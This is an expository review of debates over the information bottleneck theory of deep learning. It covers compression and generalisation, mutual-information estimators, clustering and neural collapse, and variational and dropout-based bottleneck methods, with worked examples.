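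Saturation may not be the only cause of compression, which could also occur if neurons became highly correlated or a layer dropped whole directions of the input. To look for such causes, Saxe and colleagues studied deep linear networks, in which every neuron passes on its weighted sum unchanged. A "teacher" network generated the answers from Gaussian inputs by a random linear rule plus noise, and a "student" network learned from the examples. I(X;T) has an exact formula in this setting if one assumes Gaussian noise on the hidden layer, so there is no estimation error, but the result still depends on the assumed noise.

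None of the linear students compressed. One generalised well and another overfitted badly, but the paper gives 100 inputs and 100 training examples for both, so the reason for the difference is unclear. Still, the two had similar paths in I(X;T) and very different errors on new data, which is enough to support the argument that the path in I(X;T) does not determine generalisation.

In the opposite case, tanh networks trained on 30% of the 12-bit patterns overfitted modestly but still compressed substantially. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had already seen compression alongside overfitting when they trained on 5% of the patterns. Together, these experiments cover all four combinations of compressing or not and generalising or not. They show that compression, as measured here, is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation, but they do not rule out a statistical tendency for the two to occur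 together.

### Compression without random gradients

To test whether compression needs random gradients, Saxe and colleagues trained tanh and ReLU networks in two ways. In one, each step used the gradient from a single randomly chosen example. In the other, each step used the whole training set, so the updates had no randomness. The tanh networks compressed robustly under both methods, and the ReLU networks under neither.

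The switch from drift to diffusion occurred in every setting examined, including the ReLU networks on the 12-input problem and on MNIST. It even occurred in a linear network with one hidden neuron, where the measured information could not fall because the weight grew during training.

Their explanation of the switch to diffusion does not involve compression. Small initial weights nearly all have to grow, so the gradients from different examples point in similar directions early in training. Near the minimum of the error, the average gradient approaches zero by definition, but the gradients from individual examples still point in different directions. The coincidence in time that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby relied on is weak evidence that diffusion causes compression, because diffusion also begins in networks that never compress, and compression also happens without any random steps.

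### Irrelevant inputs

Some tasks require a network to ignore part of its input, which seems to conflict with networks generalising well without compressing. Saxe and colleagues gave a linear student network 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the answer and 70 contributed only noise. They calculated the layer's information about each group separately.

Information about the 30 relevant inputs rose strongly. Information about the 70 irrelevant ones rose at first and then fell, while the network was still fitting the relevant inputs. Total information about the inputs showed no compression phase because the gain outweighed the loss.

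This result preserves part of the bottleneck idea, because the network did discard information it did not need. However, the discarding happened during fitting rather than in a later phase, and a plot of total I(X;T) could not have shown it. It is unclear how far the result applies to real data, because all inputs in the linear experiments had the same variance. In natural data, the inputs that vary most may also be the most relevant, a possibility that Saxe and colleagues did not investigate.

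### Two networks, one function

Assumed noise also has the consequence that measured information can differ between networks that behave identically. Take a linear network with one hidden neuron, which computes the output w₂w₁X. Dividing w₁ by some number c and multiplying w₂ by c leaves the output unchanged for every input, so the two networks generalise equally well. If X is standard normal and the assumed noise has standard deviation σ, the hidden neuron's information about X is

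I(X;T) = ½ log₂(1 + w₁²/(c²σ²)).

With w₁ = σ = 1, this is 3.3 bits at c = 0.1, 0.5 bits at c = 1 and 0.007 bits at c = 10. The paper's version lacks the factor of ½, which doesn't affect the argument.

The same change is possible in a ReLU network of any size, because multiplying a ReLU neuron's sum by a positive number multiplies its activation by that number. Shrinking the incoming weights of one hidden layer step by step in a trained ReLU network, and enlarging its outgoing weights to compensate, would leave the network's outputs unchanged. With fixed noise, the information plane would still show compression.

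Exact mutual information is unchanged by one-to-one recoding, which made it attractive as a common measure for comparing architectures. Adding the noise needed to make it finite removes this advantage. If the network itself adds noise to its activations, this objection no longer holds, because rescaling a layer then changes how the noise affects the output.

### The reply in the public review

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby responded while the conference paper was still under public review. As Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount in *Information Bottleneck*, they titled their response "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together" and wrote that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". As evidence, they presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues replied with the kernel density and nearest-neighbour estimates,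 which still did not show the two phases.

The counterexample is evidence against any claim that ReLU networks never compress. In the discussion section of their 2019 paper, Saxe and colleagues claim only that functions like ReLU "do not always compress", though the abstract is worded less carefully. Others have since reported both phases with ReLU. Lorenzen and colleagues mention a study that found them with an estimator based on dependency graphs. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reports them in a deeper ReLU network, using an approximation from variational inference.

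The charge that the estimation was faulty is harder to defend, because it assumes a correct finite value that a better estimator would approach. For these networks, the correct value is infinite or constant. Saxe and colleagues point out that the choice of noise is separate from the quality of the estimator. In their linear networks, they calculated the information exactly, given the noise, and still found no compression.

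Lorenzen and colleagues avoided the arbitrary choice of bins by training networks that round their activations, so that I(X;T) is finite and exact. The last tanh hidden layer compressed, and the ReLU hidden layers did not. Bins assumed for the measurement therefore cannot fully explain the compression in tanh networks, but compression still depended on the activation function.

### Bins that adapt to the network

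A more specific objection concerns how Saxe and colleagues binned ReLU activations. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the largest activation can differ by as much as two orders of magnitude between layers and between epochs. Equal bins over a single range for the whole network are therefore too wide for some layers. For example, if the largest activation in the network is 100, then 100 equal bins are each 1 wide. A layer whose activations all stay below 1 falls entirely in the lowest bin, so its measured information is zero however much its activations vary.

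They tried two remedies. The first sets new bin edges for every layer at every epoch, so that each bin contains the same number of distinct activation values. The second scales the assumed noise to the largest activation in the layer at that epoch. On the 12-input problem, one ReLU network showed no compression in its hidden layers with fixed noise, but two of those layers showed compression with adaptive noise. The results from adaptive bins agreed closely with those from adaptive noise.

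The compression was not consistent, however. Of 50 random initialisations of the same ReLU network, some compressed first and fitted afterwards, some only fitted, and some did neither in their hidden layers. The average over all 50 was nearly flat. Among the activation functions, tanh produced the most compression, but three that do not saturate at both ends also produced compression on average. One of these was a centred version of softplus, and its compression score differed from that of ordinary softplus despite their similar shapes. So measured compression does not require saturation at both ends, and using ReLU does not reliably prevent compression.

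An L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, had a much clearer effect. It made ReLU networks compress strongly late in training, when they would otherwise have started to overfit, and it drew all the layers towards one point in the information plane. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Shwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis, cites a study with a matching result on MNIST, where ReLU networks compressed with weight decay but not without it. Using bins that move with the activations rules out the possibility that smaller weights lower the measured information just by shrinking the activations, as they could with fixed bins.

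The adaptive bins handle the rescaling example, because multiplying every activation in a layer by the same number moves the bin edges too. The adaptive noise, as the paper describes it, handles the example only partly. The variance of the noise grows in proportion to the largest activation, but the variance of the activations grows with its square, so scaling the activations up still increases the measured information.

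But adaptive bins are also an assumption, and their results can contradict those from fixed bins. For the single tanh neuron, 30 adaptive bins would give log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits at every weight, as long as all the activations remain distinct in the computer's arithmetic. The fall from 4.9 to 2.0 bits between w = 1 and w = 10 would almost disappear. Adapting the bins can thus add compression to a ReLU network and remove it from a tanh neuron, which supports the view that the result depends on the measurement.

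The better-adapted measure also did not support the link between compression and generalisation. Compression correlated significantly with accuracy only in the output layer, not in the hidden layers. Chelombiev and colleagues acknowledge that their networks were very small, that they did not derive their estimators rigorously, and that their compression score was ad hoc.

Because the results depend on the estimator, some researchers have measured something else. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measure how much of the variance in a layer's input a simple decoder can reconstruct from the layer's output. Rescaling the output makes no difference to a linear decoder, which can scale it back. However, the measure depends on the decoder. Larger decoders recover more from layers with a real bottleneck, so the value is a lower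 bound and does not measure Shannon information.

### A redefined complexity term

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, keep mutual information but replace I(X;T) with a different quantity. They start from synergy, the information that several variables provide together but not separately. If a label is 1 exactly when two random bits differ, neither bit alone says anything about it, but the pair determines it. In the convention used here, their objective is

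I(Z;Y) − (β/2N) Σᵢ [ I(X₋ᵢ;Q) + I(Xᵢ;Q) ].

Z is the network's output, Xᵢ is one of the N input features, and X₋ᵢ is all the others. Q is a variable built from Z and the label Y that gives more weight to output-label pairs that occur more often than they would by chance. The second term penalizes outputs that can be predicted from a single feature or from all the features but one. Westphal and colleagues show that it becomes infinite only under limited conditions.

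They report that this penalty falls during training for five activation functions, including ReLU, on the problem Saxe and colleagues used, while the standard measure falls only for tanh. The penalty also falls in image classifiers of 20 to 110 layers. They also trained BERT, a language model, further to classify news headlines, but the paths were erratic unless they first trained it on random labels for three epochs.

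These results do not show that the original theory was right about ReLU networks, because the quantity that falls is not the one in dispute. The new penalty does not include the hidden layers. The theorem that connects the two objectives also assumes perfect training accuracy, with Q, Z and Y all equal. Under that assumption the penalty depends only on the inputs and the labels, so every network that fits the training data perfectly ends at the same value, regardless of what its hidden layers keep or how well it does on new data. The theorem shows only that the new objective is never lower than the old one. When I(X;T) is infinite, the old objective is −∞ and the theorem is trivially true.

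For the eight three-bit patterns, if the label is the first bit and the network is always right, the penalty is 0.5 bits before multiplication by β. If the label is the parity of the three bits, the penalty is zero, because no single bit or pair of bits gives any information about the label. The penalty therefore favours parity, where flipping any single bit changes the label.

An output can be sensitive to noise even when its mutual information with the noise is zero. Suppose the output is 1 exactly when a random input bit differs from a noise bit. The output and the noise bit then have no mutual information, yet changing the noise bit always changes the output. This is a problem for the argument that synergy helps generalisation, which depends partly on the idea that an output with little mutual information with the noise must be insensitive to it. Westphal and colleagues also report a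 correlation of −0.79 between synergy and the generalisation gap in image classifiers of eight depths. They measured synergy between the images and the random crops and flips used in training, so the correlation is not direct evidence about the new penalty.

The measurement problems also remain. Westphal and colleagues still use binning for their main results, though they repeat them with another estimator. They rescale both axes of their plots to run from 0 to 1, so the plots show the direction of a change but not its size in bits. Their comparison applies the standard measure only to the final layer. In the image classifiers, this is the output layer, and the measure shows little compression there. However, Saxe and colleagues and Lorenzen and colleagues both found compression in the output layer of much smaller ReLU networks.

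## The view that training clusters the representations

In a deterministic network, measured information depends on bins or noise that are not part of the network. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues instead built noise into the network, so that I(X;T) is finite and describes the network as it runs. They conclude that compression, when it happens, comes from clustering: training draws together the representations of inputs with the same label until the noise makes them indistinguishable. Deterministic networks cluster too, and on this view the earlier plots of compression reflected clustering.

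### A network that runs with noise

Each hidden layer of their noisy network computes

T_ℓ = f_ℓ(T_ℓ₋₁) + Z_ℓ,

where f_ℓ is the layer's ordinary function and Z_ℓ is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, independent for each neuron. The output layer has no noise. Each layer passes its noisy activations to the next, so the data processing inequality holds again. The choice of σ remains. Goldfeld and colleagues recommend tuning it for performance on held-out data, though they sometimes used more noise than that because it makes the information easier to estimate.

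Noisy networks are a guide to ordinary ones only if a little noise changes a network very little. To check this, they trained convolutional tanh networks on MNIST, eight for each noise level, and counted the errors on 10,000 validation images.

| Noise in training | Mean number of errors |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| σ = 0.05 | 50 |
| σ = 0.1 | 51 |
| σ = 0.2 | 86 |
| σ = 0.5 | about 2,200 |
| Dropout | 39 |

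Noise of up to 0.1 had almost no effect on the number of errors, which varied by five to seven between runs anyway. The representations in these networks also pointed in similar directions to those in the noiseless network, though the similarity fell as σ grew. But according to the appendix, all the networks were deterministic at test time. The check therefore shows that training with a little noise produces a similar network, but it does not measure how well that network performs with its noise on.

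### Estimating the information

The estimator relies on I(X;T) = h(T) − h(T|X), where h is differential entropy, and on knowing the exact distribution of the noise. It has four steps:

1. Run n inputs through the network and record the layer's activations just before its own noise enters.
2. Place a Gaussian of standard deviation σ on each recorded point. The average of these n Gaussians approximates the distribution of T, and its entropy estimates h(T).
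3. Run a single input through many times, with fresh noise in the earlier layers, and treat the recorded points in the same way. Repeat for every input and average the entropies to estimate h(T|X).
4. Subtract the second estimate from the first.

The entropy of a mixture of Gaussians has no closed-form formula, so the computer estimates it by drawing random points from the mixture and averaging the negative logarithm of the mixture's density at those points. The first hidden layer doesn't need step 3, because no noise enters before that layer and h(T|X) is therefore the entropy of the layer's own noise. Goldfeld and colleagues call this method the sample-propagation estimator.

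For a tanh layer with d neurons, they prove that the expected error is at most

(8c^d + d ln(1 + 1/σ²)) / 4√n,

where c is a constant. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and the number needed grows exponentially with the width of the layer. For one plot of the 12-input network, an error of a tenth of the vertical scale, or about 1.2 bits, would require 4 billion samples. They found that 4 million were enough, because adding more did not change the curves. At 4 million samples the theorem guarantees only an error below about 36 bits, three times the largest possible value of I(X;T), so confidence in the plots depends on that stability check. The check has a known weakness, as their appendix acknowledges: repeated estimates can agree with one another and still share the same bias.

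For wider layers, ruling out a substantial bias in the worst case takes an infeasible number of samples. With σ near 0.1, it takes at least 2^(0.99d) samples for a layer of d neurons, which is about 10³⁸ for 128 neurons.

### One neuron and four inputs

A small example shows what the information measures. A tanh neuron with noise of σ = 0.01 receives one of four inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class and 3 belongs to the other. The weight w starts at zero and grows during training, and the constant that the neuron adds to its sum settles at about −2.3w, which puts the steep part of the tanh curve between 1 and 3. Taking the constant to be exactly −2.3w throughout, and the inputs to be equally likely, gives these values:

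| w | Activations for −3, −1, 1 and 3 | Distinguishable clusters | I(X;T) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.49, −0.32, −0.13, 0.07 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | −1.00, −1.00, −0.86, 0.60 | 3 | 1.51 |
| 3 | −1.00, −1.00, −1.00, 0.97 | 2 | 0.81 |

At w = 0.1, neighbouring activations are at least 16 standard deviations of the noise apart, so the input can be identified from T. At w = 1, the activations for −3 and −1 differ by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, too little to tell from T which of the two inputs produced it. At w = 3, the activation for 1 is also too close to those for −3 and −1 to tell them apart.

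As in any noisy channel, the information depends on how many inputs a receiver can tell apart, so k equally likely clusters give log₂ k bits. Clusters of unequal size give less, so the three clusters here give about 1.5 bits instead of 1.58. The final 0.81 bits equals the entropy of the label, so the neuron retains only the input's class. The neuron fits first and compresses afterwards, much as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described, but without random gradients.

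With much larger noise, however, the three inputs of the first class are indistinguishable at every weight, and I(X;T) only rises as the two classes move apart.

Compression does not require saturation either. A leaky ReLU leaves positive sums unchanged and divides negative sums by ten, so it never flattens. Goldfeld and colleagues give a two-neuron example in which training moves one class to the negative side, where activations lie ten times closer together, and the information about the input falls. They chose the starting weights to make the effect visible, so the example shows that such compression is possible but not that it is common.

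### Clusters in the 12-input network

They then trained a noisy version of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's tanh network, with σ = 0.005. Its fifth layer has three neurons, so each representation is a point in a cube. Until epoch 28, the points spread out along a curve and I(X;T) rose. Around epoch 80, they began to cluster and I(X;T) fell. It fell further as the saturating neurons pushed the points into opposite corners of the cube. This is better evidence for a compression phase than the original plots, because the falling quantity is the mutual information of the network they trained.

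Building the noise into the network makes I(X;T) well defined, but how much the network compresses still depends on the noise level. With σ doubled to 0.01, the neurons saturated and the points clustered as before, but compression was very mild. The wider noise had already blurred neighbouring points before they drew together, so clustering removed little more information about the input.

The activation function also mattered. Noisy ReLU networks showed almost no compression, because some points collected at zero but others moved outwards without limit. A linear network did compress, by forming several clusters and projecting them into fewer dimensions, though its test accuracy was only 89%. Saxe and colleagues had found no compression in their linear networks, which learned a different task.

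Goldfeld and colleagues suppressed clustering to test whether it causes the compression. After each training step, they nudged the rows of every weight matrix towards length one and right angles to each other. This kept the weights from growing, and most neurons never saturated. The tight clusters disappeared, and so did the compression, apart from small fluctuations early on.

The network without clusters generalised slightly better, with a test accuracy of 98% against 97%. The test loss of the clustered network began to rise at about epoch 3,200, while layers 4 and 5 were compressing, but that of the other network did not rise. One percentage point on one small problem is poor evidence that clustering does harm, particularly as limiting the weights may itself help generalisation. But the experiment shows that a network can generalise well without tight clusters. Geiger draws the same conclusion,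 and considers it plausible but unproven that clustering by class is sufficient for good performance.

### What the bins were tracking

As with the single tanh neuron, the binned estimate of I(X;T) in a deterministic network is the entropy of the bins, which falls as representations concentrate in fewer bins. Binned entropy therefore measures clustering at the scale of one bin. In the noisy networks, Goldfeld and colleagues could compare binned entropy with the mutual information. With bins of width 10σ, the two had different values but rose and fell together.

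The original plots therefore showed a real change in how the networks arranged their inputs, even though mutual information could not have fallen in those deterministic networks. Geiger accepts much of this but adds that, with fixed bins, the estimate also falls when all the representations in a layer contract towards one point, because more of them then share a bin even if they form no clusters. He therefore treats clustering as one of two geometric explanations for the plots and does not call it the phenomenon that matters in training.

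Binned entropy becomes useless in wide layers. Goldfeld and colleagues examined an MNIST network trained with dropout and run without it. Even with two bins per neuron, a layer of 128 neurons has 2¹²⁸ possible combinations of bins, so almost every image gets its own combination. The entropy stayed near its maximum of 13.3 bits throughout training.

Two other measurements showed that this network clustered nonetheless. The binned entropy of single neurons in the third layer fell by an average of at least 0.003 bits per epoch, or roughly 0.4 bits over training. The distances between representations were stronger evidence. In the two fully connected layers, the distances between images of the same digit were largely separate from the distances between images of different digits after a single epoch. The two convolutional layers before them showed little of this separation. A network can therefore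 cluster substantially while its line in the information plane stays flat.

### Dropout as the source of noise

Few networks in practice add Gaussian noise to every layer, but many use dropout. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023), in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, found that ordinary dropout, which multiplies each activation by 0 or 1 at random, does not make I(X;T) finite when the inputs are continuous.

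With 128 neurons and a 20% chance of dropping each one, the probability that none is dropped is about 4 in 10 trillion. When none is dropped, the layer is deterministic and carries infinite information about the input, and an infinite value multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite. Not knowing which neurons were dropped can reduce the information by at most 128 bits, one per neuron, so it remains infinite. The only exception is dropout that always cuts the layer off from the input, in which case I(X;T) is zero.

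Continuous multipliers make the information I(X;T) finite under fairly mild conditions. In Gaussian dropout, each activation is multiplied by a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, so σ is the size of the noise relative to the activation. The noise vanishes as an activation approaches zero, so the theorem requires that not too many activations be very close to zero. For ReLU networks, it is enough that the inputs are bounded and have a bounded probability density. Because the noise is proportional to the activations, multiplying a whole layer by a constant leaves I(X;T) unchanged. Uniform shrinking, Geiger's alternative to clustering, therefore cannot by itself cause compression under Gaussian dropout.

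Adilova and colleagues estimated the information with a mixture of Gaussians, as Goldfeld and colleagues had done, but made the width of each Gaussian proportional to the activations. They studied two networks on MNIST and an 18-layer residual network that had 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10. All three networks showed clear compression by this estimate, but none when the information was estimated by binning.

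Adilova and colleagues suggest that the disagreement arose either because the compression under multiplicative noise is not geometric or because there were too few samples for binning to work. The earlier MNIST network gives the second explanation some support, since the binning estimate also stayed flat there while the distances between representations revealed clusters. This evidence is not decisive, because Adilova and colleagues did not show that their own networks clustered.

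They also call the link between compression and generalisation "questionable", because their values of I(X;T) were often orders of magnitude larger than those of I(T;Y). If the estimates are accurate, these networks did well while keeping much information unrelated to the label. The values also apply only while dropout is on, and people normally switch it off after training.

### Neural collapse

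A separate line of work describes clustering directly, with no estimate of information. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers, using three architectures and seven datasets. They looked at what happens after a network classifies practically every training image correctly, if training continues to push the loss towards zero. They found four tendencies in the last hidden layer and the classifier that reads it:

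- The representations of training images in the same class shrink towards their class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and point as far apart as possible. With three classes the angles between them approach 120°, and with ten classes about 96°.
- The classifier's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.
- The network's choice of label reduces to picking the class with the nearest mean.

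The neuron with four inputs is a small example of the first tendency. If small noise blurs the differences within each class but not the gaps between classes, I(X;T) falls to the entropy of the label, which is 3.3 bits for ten equally common classes.

Later work largely takes this geometry for granted. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025), a study of networks that learn tasks in sequence, describes the geometry as provably optimal for standard training objectives. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) uses the angles between the classifier's weight vectors as a convenient proxy for it when deciding which inputs to test first. But a network whose geometry is optimal for the training objective may still generalise poorly, and many of the proofs ignore the input data by treating the representations as free variables.

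Papyan and colleagues report that accuracy on new images and resistance to adversarial changes (small changes chosen to cause errors) improved as the collapse progressed, but the collapse may not have caused these improvements. *Towards understanding neural collapse in supervised contrastive learning* (2023) describes the value of training past zero error as "hotly debated". The collapse also concerns training images. The memorising encoder, which looks up each training example's label, collapses perfectly on them but does no better than chance on new data.

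Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, connect the collapse to both compression and generalisation. Their key quantity, V, is the average squared distance of a representation from its class mean, over all possible inputs, after rescaling the layer so that its longest representation has length 1. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on that scale, they prove that

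I(X;T) − I(T;Y) ≤ V / 2σ²,

where the result is in nats, units of about 1.44 bits. If V = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the layer keeps at most 0.7 bits about the input beyond what it keeps about the label. At σ = 0.01 the limit is 72 bits. The noise exists only in the analysis, so the old dependence on σ returns, although shrinking the whole layer no longer affects the result.

A second theorem uses the same V to limit the classification error. For two classes whose means each lie 0.5 on the correct side of the boundary, V = 0.01 guarantees an error of at most 3.8%. Both theorems give upper limits, so tight clusters are sufficient but not necessary. This is consistent with the network that generalised well without them. A third theorem uses the size of the network's weights to limit the difference between V and the spread on the training set. This step is needed to infer anything about new inputs from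 collapse on the training set.

Sakamoto and Sato also propose an explanation for why compression comes late. They analyse ordinary gradient descent with weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, and show that the spread within classes can keep shrinking long after the network has fitted its training data. How long this takes depends on the strength of the weight decay. They propose that the same delay explains grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training data suddenly starts to do well on new data much later. This account fits the finding of Saxe and colleagues that tanh networks compress without random gradients, and the finding of Chelombiev and colleagues that a penalty on large weights makes ReLU networks compress. However, the analysis of the delay simplifies the network by leaving out the nonlinear function in the layer whose representations collapse.

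## The view that the bottleneck should be built in with noise

Ordinary training compresses the representations in some networks but not others, depending on the activation function, the weights and the noise. To train a network to discard information, one can instead add noise to a layer, let training reduce the noise, and include a penalty in the loss that grows as the noise falls. Training then keeps the noise low only where precision helps to predict the label.

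Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) turned this idea into a practical method in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*. The algorithm Tishby and colleagues had used to solve the bottleneck problem is infeasible for deep networks, so Alemi and colleagues replaced both information terms with bounds they could estimate from small batches of examples.

### Two bounds and a loss

The method starts with a noisy encoder. For each input x, a network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every unit of the layer T, and the layer's activations are

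T = μ(x) + σ(x)ε,

where ε is fresh standard normal noise. Goldfeld and colleagues fixed σ for the whole network, but here it can differ for every unit and every input. The distribution of ε does not depend on the weights, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust both μ and σ.

The label term I(T;Y) depends on P(y|t), the true distribution of the label given the representation, which is too hard to calculate. A second network, the decoder, supplies an approximation q(y|t). Because the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is never negative,

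I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|t)],

where E is the average over inputs, labels and noise. H(Y) does not depend on the network, so raising this lower bound means reducing the average of −log q(y|t). That average is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. Soflaei, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Aggregated Learning*, prove that the two sides are equal only when the decoder matches P(y|t) exactly. With any other decoder, the bound understates the label information in T.

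The input term I(X;T) is the average divergence of p(t|x) from P(t), the distribution of activations over all inputs. P(t) is also too hard to calculate, so Alemi and colleagues replaced it with a fixed reference distribution r(t), a standard normal for each unit. This gives an upper bound:

I(X;T) ≤ E[ D(p(t|x) ‖ r(t)) ].

The bound is too high by D(P(t) ‖ r(t)), so it is exact only if the activations, taken over all inputs, follow the reference distribution. Putting the two bounds together gives a loss to minimise, averaged over the training examples:

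−log q(y|t) + β D(p(t|x) ‖ r(t)).

When β = 0, the loss is just the cross-entropy. If the target is the input itself and β = 1, the loss is that of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a noisy code.

*On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck* (2019) points out that this construction adds an assumption. The original bottleneck assumes that T depends on the label only through X. The variational version also assumes that the label depends on X only through T, which is false if T loses any of the information X has about the label. The paper shows that one can drop the first assumption by optimising a lower bound on I(T;Y) that follows from the model itself.

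### The cost of one unit

For a Gaussian unit and a standard normal reference, the divergence has an exact formula, in nats:

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

A unit with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input has zero penalty, and it carries no information because its output does not depend on x. A unit with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 has a penalty of 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits. Once σ is small, each tenfold cut in σ adds another 2.3 nats, so a unit with no noise would have an infinite penalty.

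This penalty can be far higher than the information the unit carries. Suppose there are only two inputs, equally likely, with means of 2 and −2 and σ = 0.5 for both. I(X;T) cannot exceed 1 bit, but the penalty is 3.3 bits. Shrinking the means and the noise together to about half their size leaves the information unchanged and lowers the penalty to 2.0 bits. Unlike mutual information, the penalty therefore depends on the scale of the activations. Its first term, ½μ², penalizes large activations.

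### What the variational bottleneck achieved

On MNIST, Alemi and colleagues used a noisy layer of 256 units and a decoder with a single layer of weights. With β = 0.001, the network misclassified 1.13% of the test images, compared with 1.38% for a deterministic network without regularisation and 1.34% for one with dropout. The closest competitor, a penalty on overconfident predictions, had an error rate of 1.17% in the paper that introduced it, but 1.36% when Alemi and colleagues ran it themselves. The difference between 1.13% and 1.17% is four images in 10,000, and they do not claim that their method is the best regulariser.

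In the best networks, the information term was between 10 and 100 bits per image. Above β ≈ 0.01 the error rose sharply, because the layer then carried less than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart. At very small β, training drove σ towards zero and the network overfitted, keeping more label information on the training images but not necessarily on the test images. Because the experimenters set β, these results are better evidence than a correlation across networks would be that limiting information can help generalisation. But raising β also shrinks the activations and increases the noise, and either change might help for other reasons.

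For ImageNet, a set of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, they trained only a small network, whose inputs were the 1,536 values that a pretrained network computes just before its output.

| Small network on pretrained features | Accuracy | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 78.75% | not applicable |
| Noisy layer, β = 0 | 78.87% | over 10,000 bits |
| Noisy layer, β = 0.01 | 80.12% | about 45 bits |

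The pretrained network's classifier reached 80.4%, so the bottleneck improved on a comparable small network but did not beat the original. Alemi and colleagues suspect that their hyperparameters or training time were inadequate. The 45 bits is an upper bound on the information the layer keeps about each image, though they describe it as the amount itself. If the million training images were the only possible inputs, I(X;T) could not exceed 20 bits, however little noise the layer had.

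Alemi and colleagues also claimed that their networks were more resistant to adversarial changes than deterministic ones.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Achille and Soatto (2016), in *Information Dropout*, arrived at a similar loss at the same time, but they multiplied the activations by noise. The layer first computes f(x) as usual, and the network also outputs a noise level α(x). Then

T = ε f(x), where ln ε is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation α(x).

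Ordinary dropout is the special case where ε is either zero or a fixed positive number, with probabilities that do not depend on the input.

For ReLU networks, their reference distribution spreads ln T evenly over the whole number line and reserves some probability for T = 0. Multiplying an activation by a constant only shifts ln T along the line, where the reference is equally dense everywhere. The cost of a non-zero activation therefore depends on its noise and not on its size, and the loss is

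−log q(y|t) − β ln α(x),

plus a constant. (The paper prints this formula with both signs reversed, which makes it a quantity to maximise.) Halving α adds 0.69β to the loss. Rescaling every activation leaves the cost unchanged, which suits ReLU networks better than the Gaussian reference does. The drawback is that an even spread over an infinite line cannot have a total probability of 1. The constant is then arbitrary, so the cost can show that one setting passes more information than another but not how many bits either passes.

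Achille and Soatto also argue that noise can improve the bottleneck objective itself, as well as help calculate it. Their example is recovering a random bit from an unreliable observation. If the observation is wrong one time in ten, copying it gives I(X;T) = 1 and I(T;Y) = 0.53, while a constant gives zero for both. At β = 0.53, both codes have an objective of about zero. A code that copies the observation but flips it one time in ten has I(X;T) = 0.53 and I(T;Y) = 0.32, so its objective is about 0.04, higher than that of either deterministic code.

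Their main empirical claim was that information dropout generalises at least as well as ordinary dropout, especially in small networks. They suggested that ordinary dropout removes too much of a small network's limited capacity, while α(x) can adapt. They also tested whether the method discards irrelevant information by pasting MNIST digits over CIFAR-10 photographs and training a network to classify the photographs. They then trained a second network to read the digit from the first network's representation. As β rose, the second network did worse and the first did better, until β was so large that the first lost information it needed to classify the photographs.

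This result fits the bottleneck account well, but the second network always received the representation with its noise on, so the experiment does not show whether the digit would have been readable with the noise off. Achille and Soatto capped α at 0.7 because letting the noise grow further led to poor generalisation. They also claimed that the method produces statistically independent units.

### When the input fixes the label

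Most classification datasets give each image exactly one label. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, show that β then no longer controls how much a representation compresses. By the data processing inequality, I(X;T) is at least I(T;Y), and I(T;Y) is at most H(Y), so

I(T;Y) − βI(X;T) ≤ (1 − β) I(T;Y) ≤ (1 − β) H(Y).

A representation that copies the label has I(X;T) = I(T;Y) = H(Y) and reaches this limit, so it is optimal for every β between 0 and 1. At β = 1, all points on the sloping part of the optimal curve are equally good, and at β = 0, all points on the flat part are equally good. No value of β therefore makes any point the unique optimum except the corner, where the representation copies the label.

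The curve also contains trivial codes along its whole slope. With ten equally common classes, H(Y) = 3.32 bits. Suppose T is the label half the time and a separate blank symbol otherwise. All 3.32 bits of uncertainty about the label remain when T is blank and none remain when it isn't, so I(T;Y) is 1.66 bits. T depends on the input only through the label, so I(X;T) is also 1.66 bits and the code lies exactly on the optimal curve. Changing the probability of sending the label gives every other point on the slope.

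Stronger compression need not produce useful categories, because merging two breeds of dog scores no better on the objective than merging a dog with a teapot. With ten equal classes, any division into two groups of five gives 1 bit on both axes, and so does a code that sends the label about 30% of the time. Kolchinsky and colleagues do not deny that useful codes may also lie on the curve, but finding them requires another criterion.

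If a network classifies every training example correctly, every hidden layer must contain all H(Y) bits of information about the training labels. Later layers can compress more, but they cannot give up label information in exchange, although Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had suggested that they do. Their networks had slightly random labels, but Kolchinsky and colleagues show that slight randomness has little effect. If the labels are within a small distance ε of being deterministic, the best solutions lie within order −ε log ε of the corner. Training labels can be deterministic even when experts would disagree about an image, because a training set that contains the image once gives it one label.

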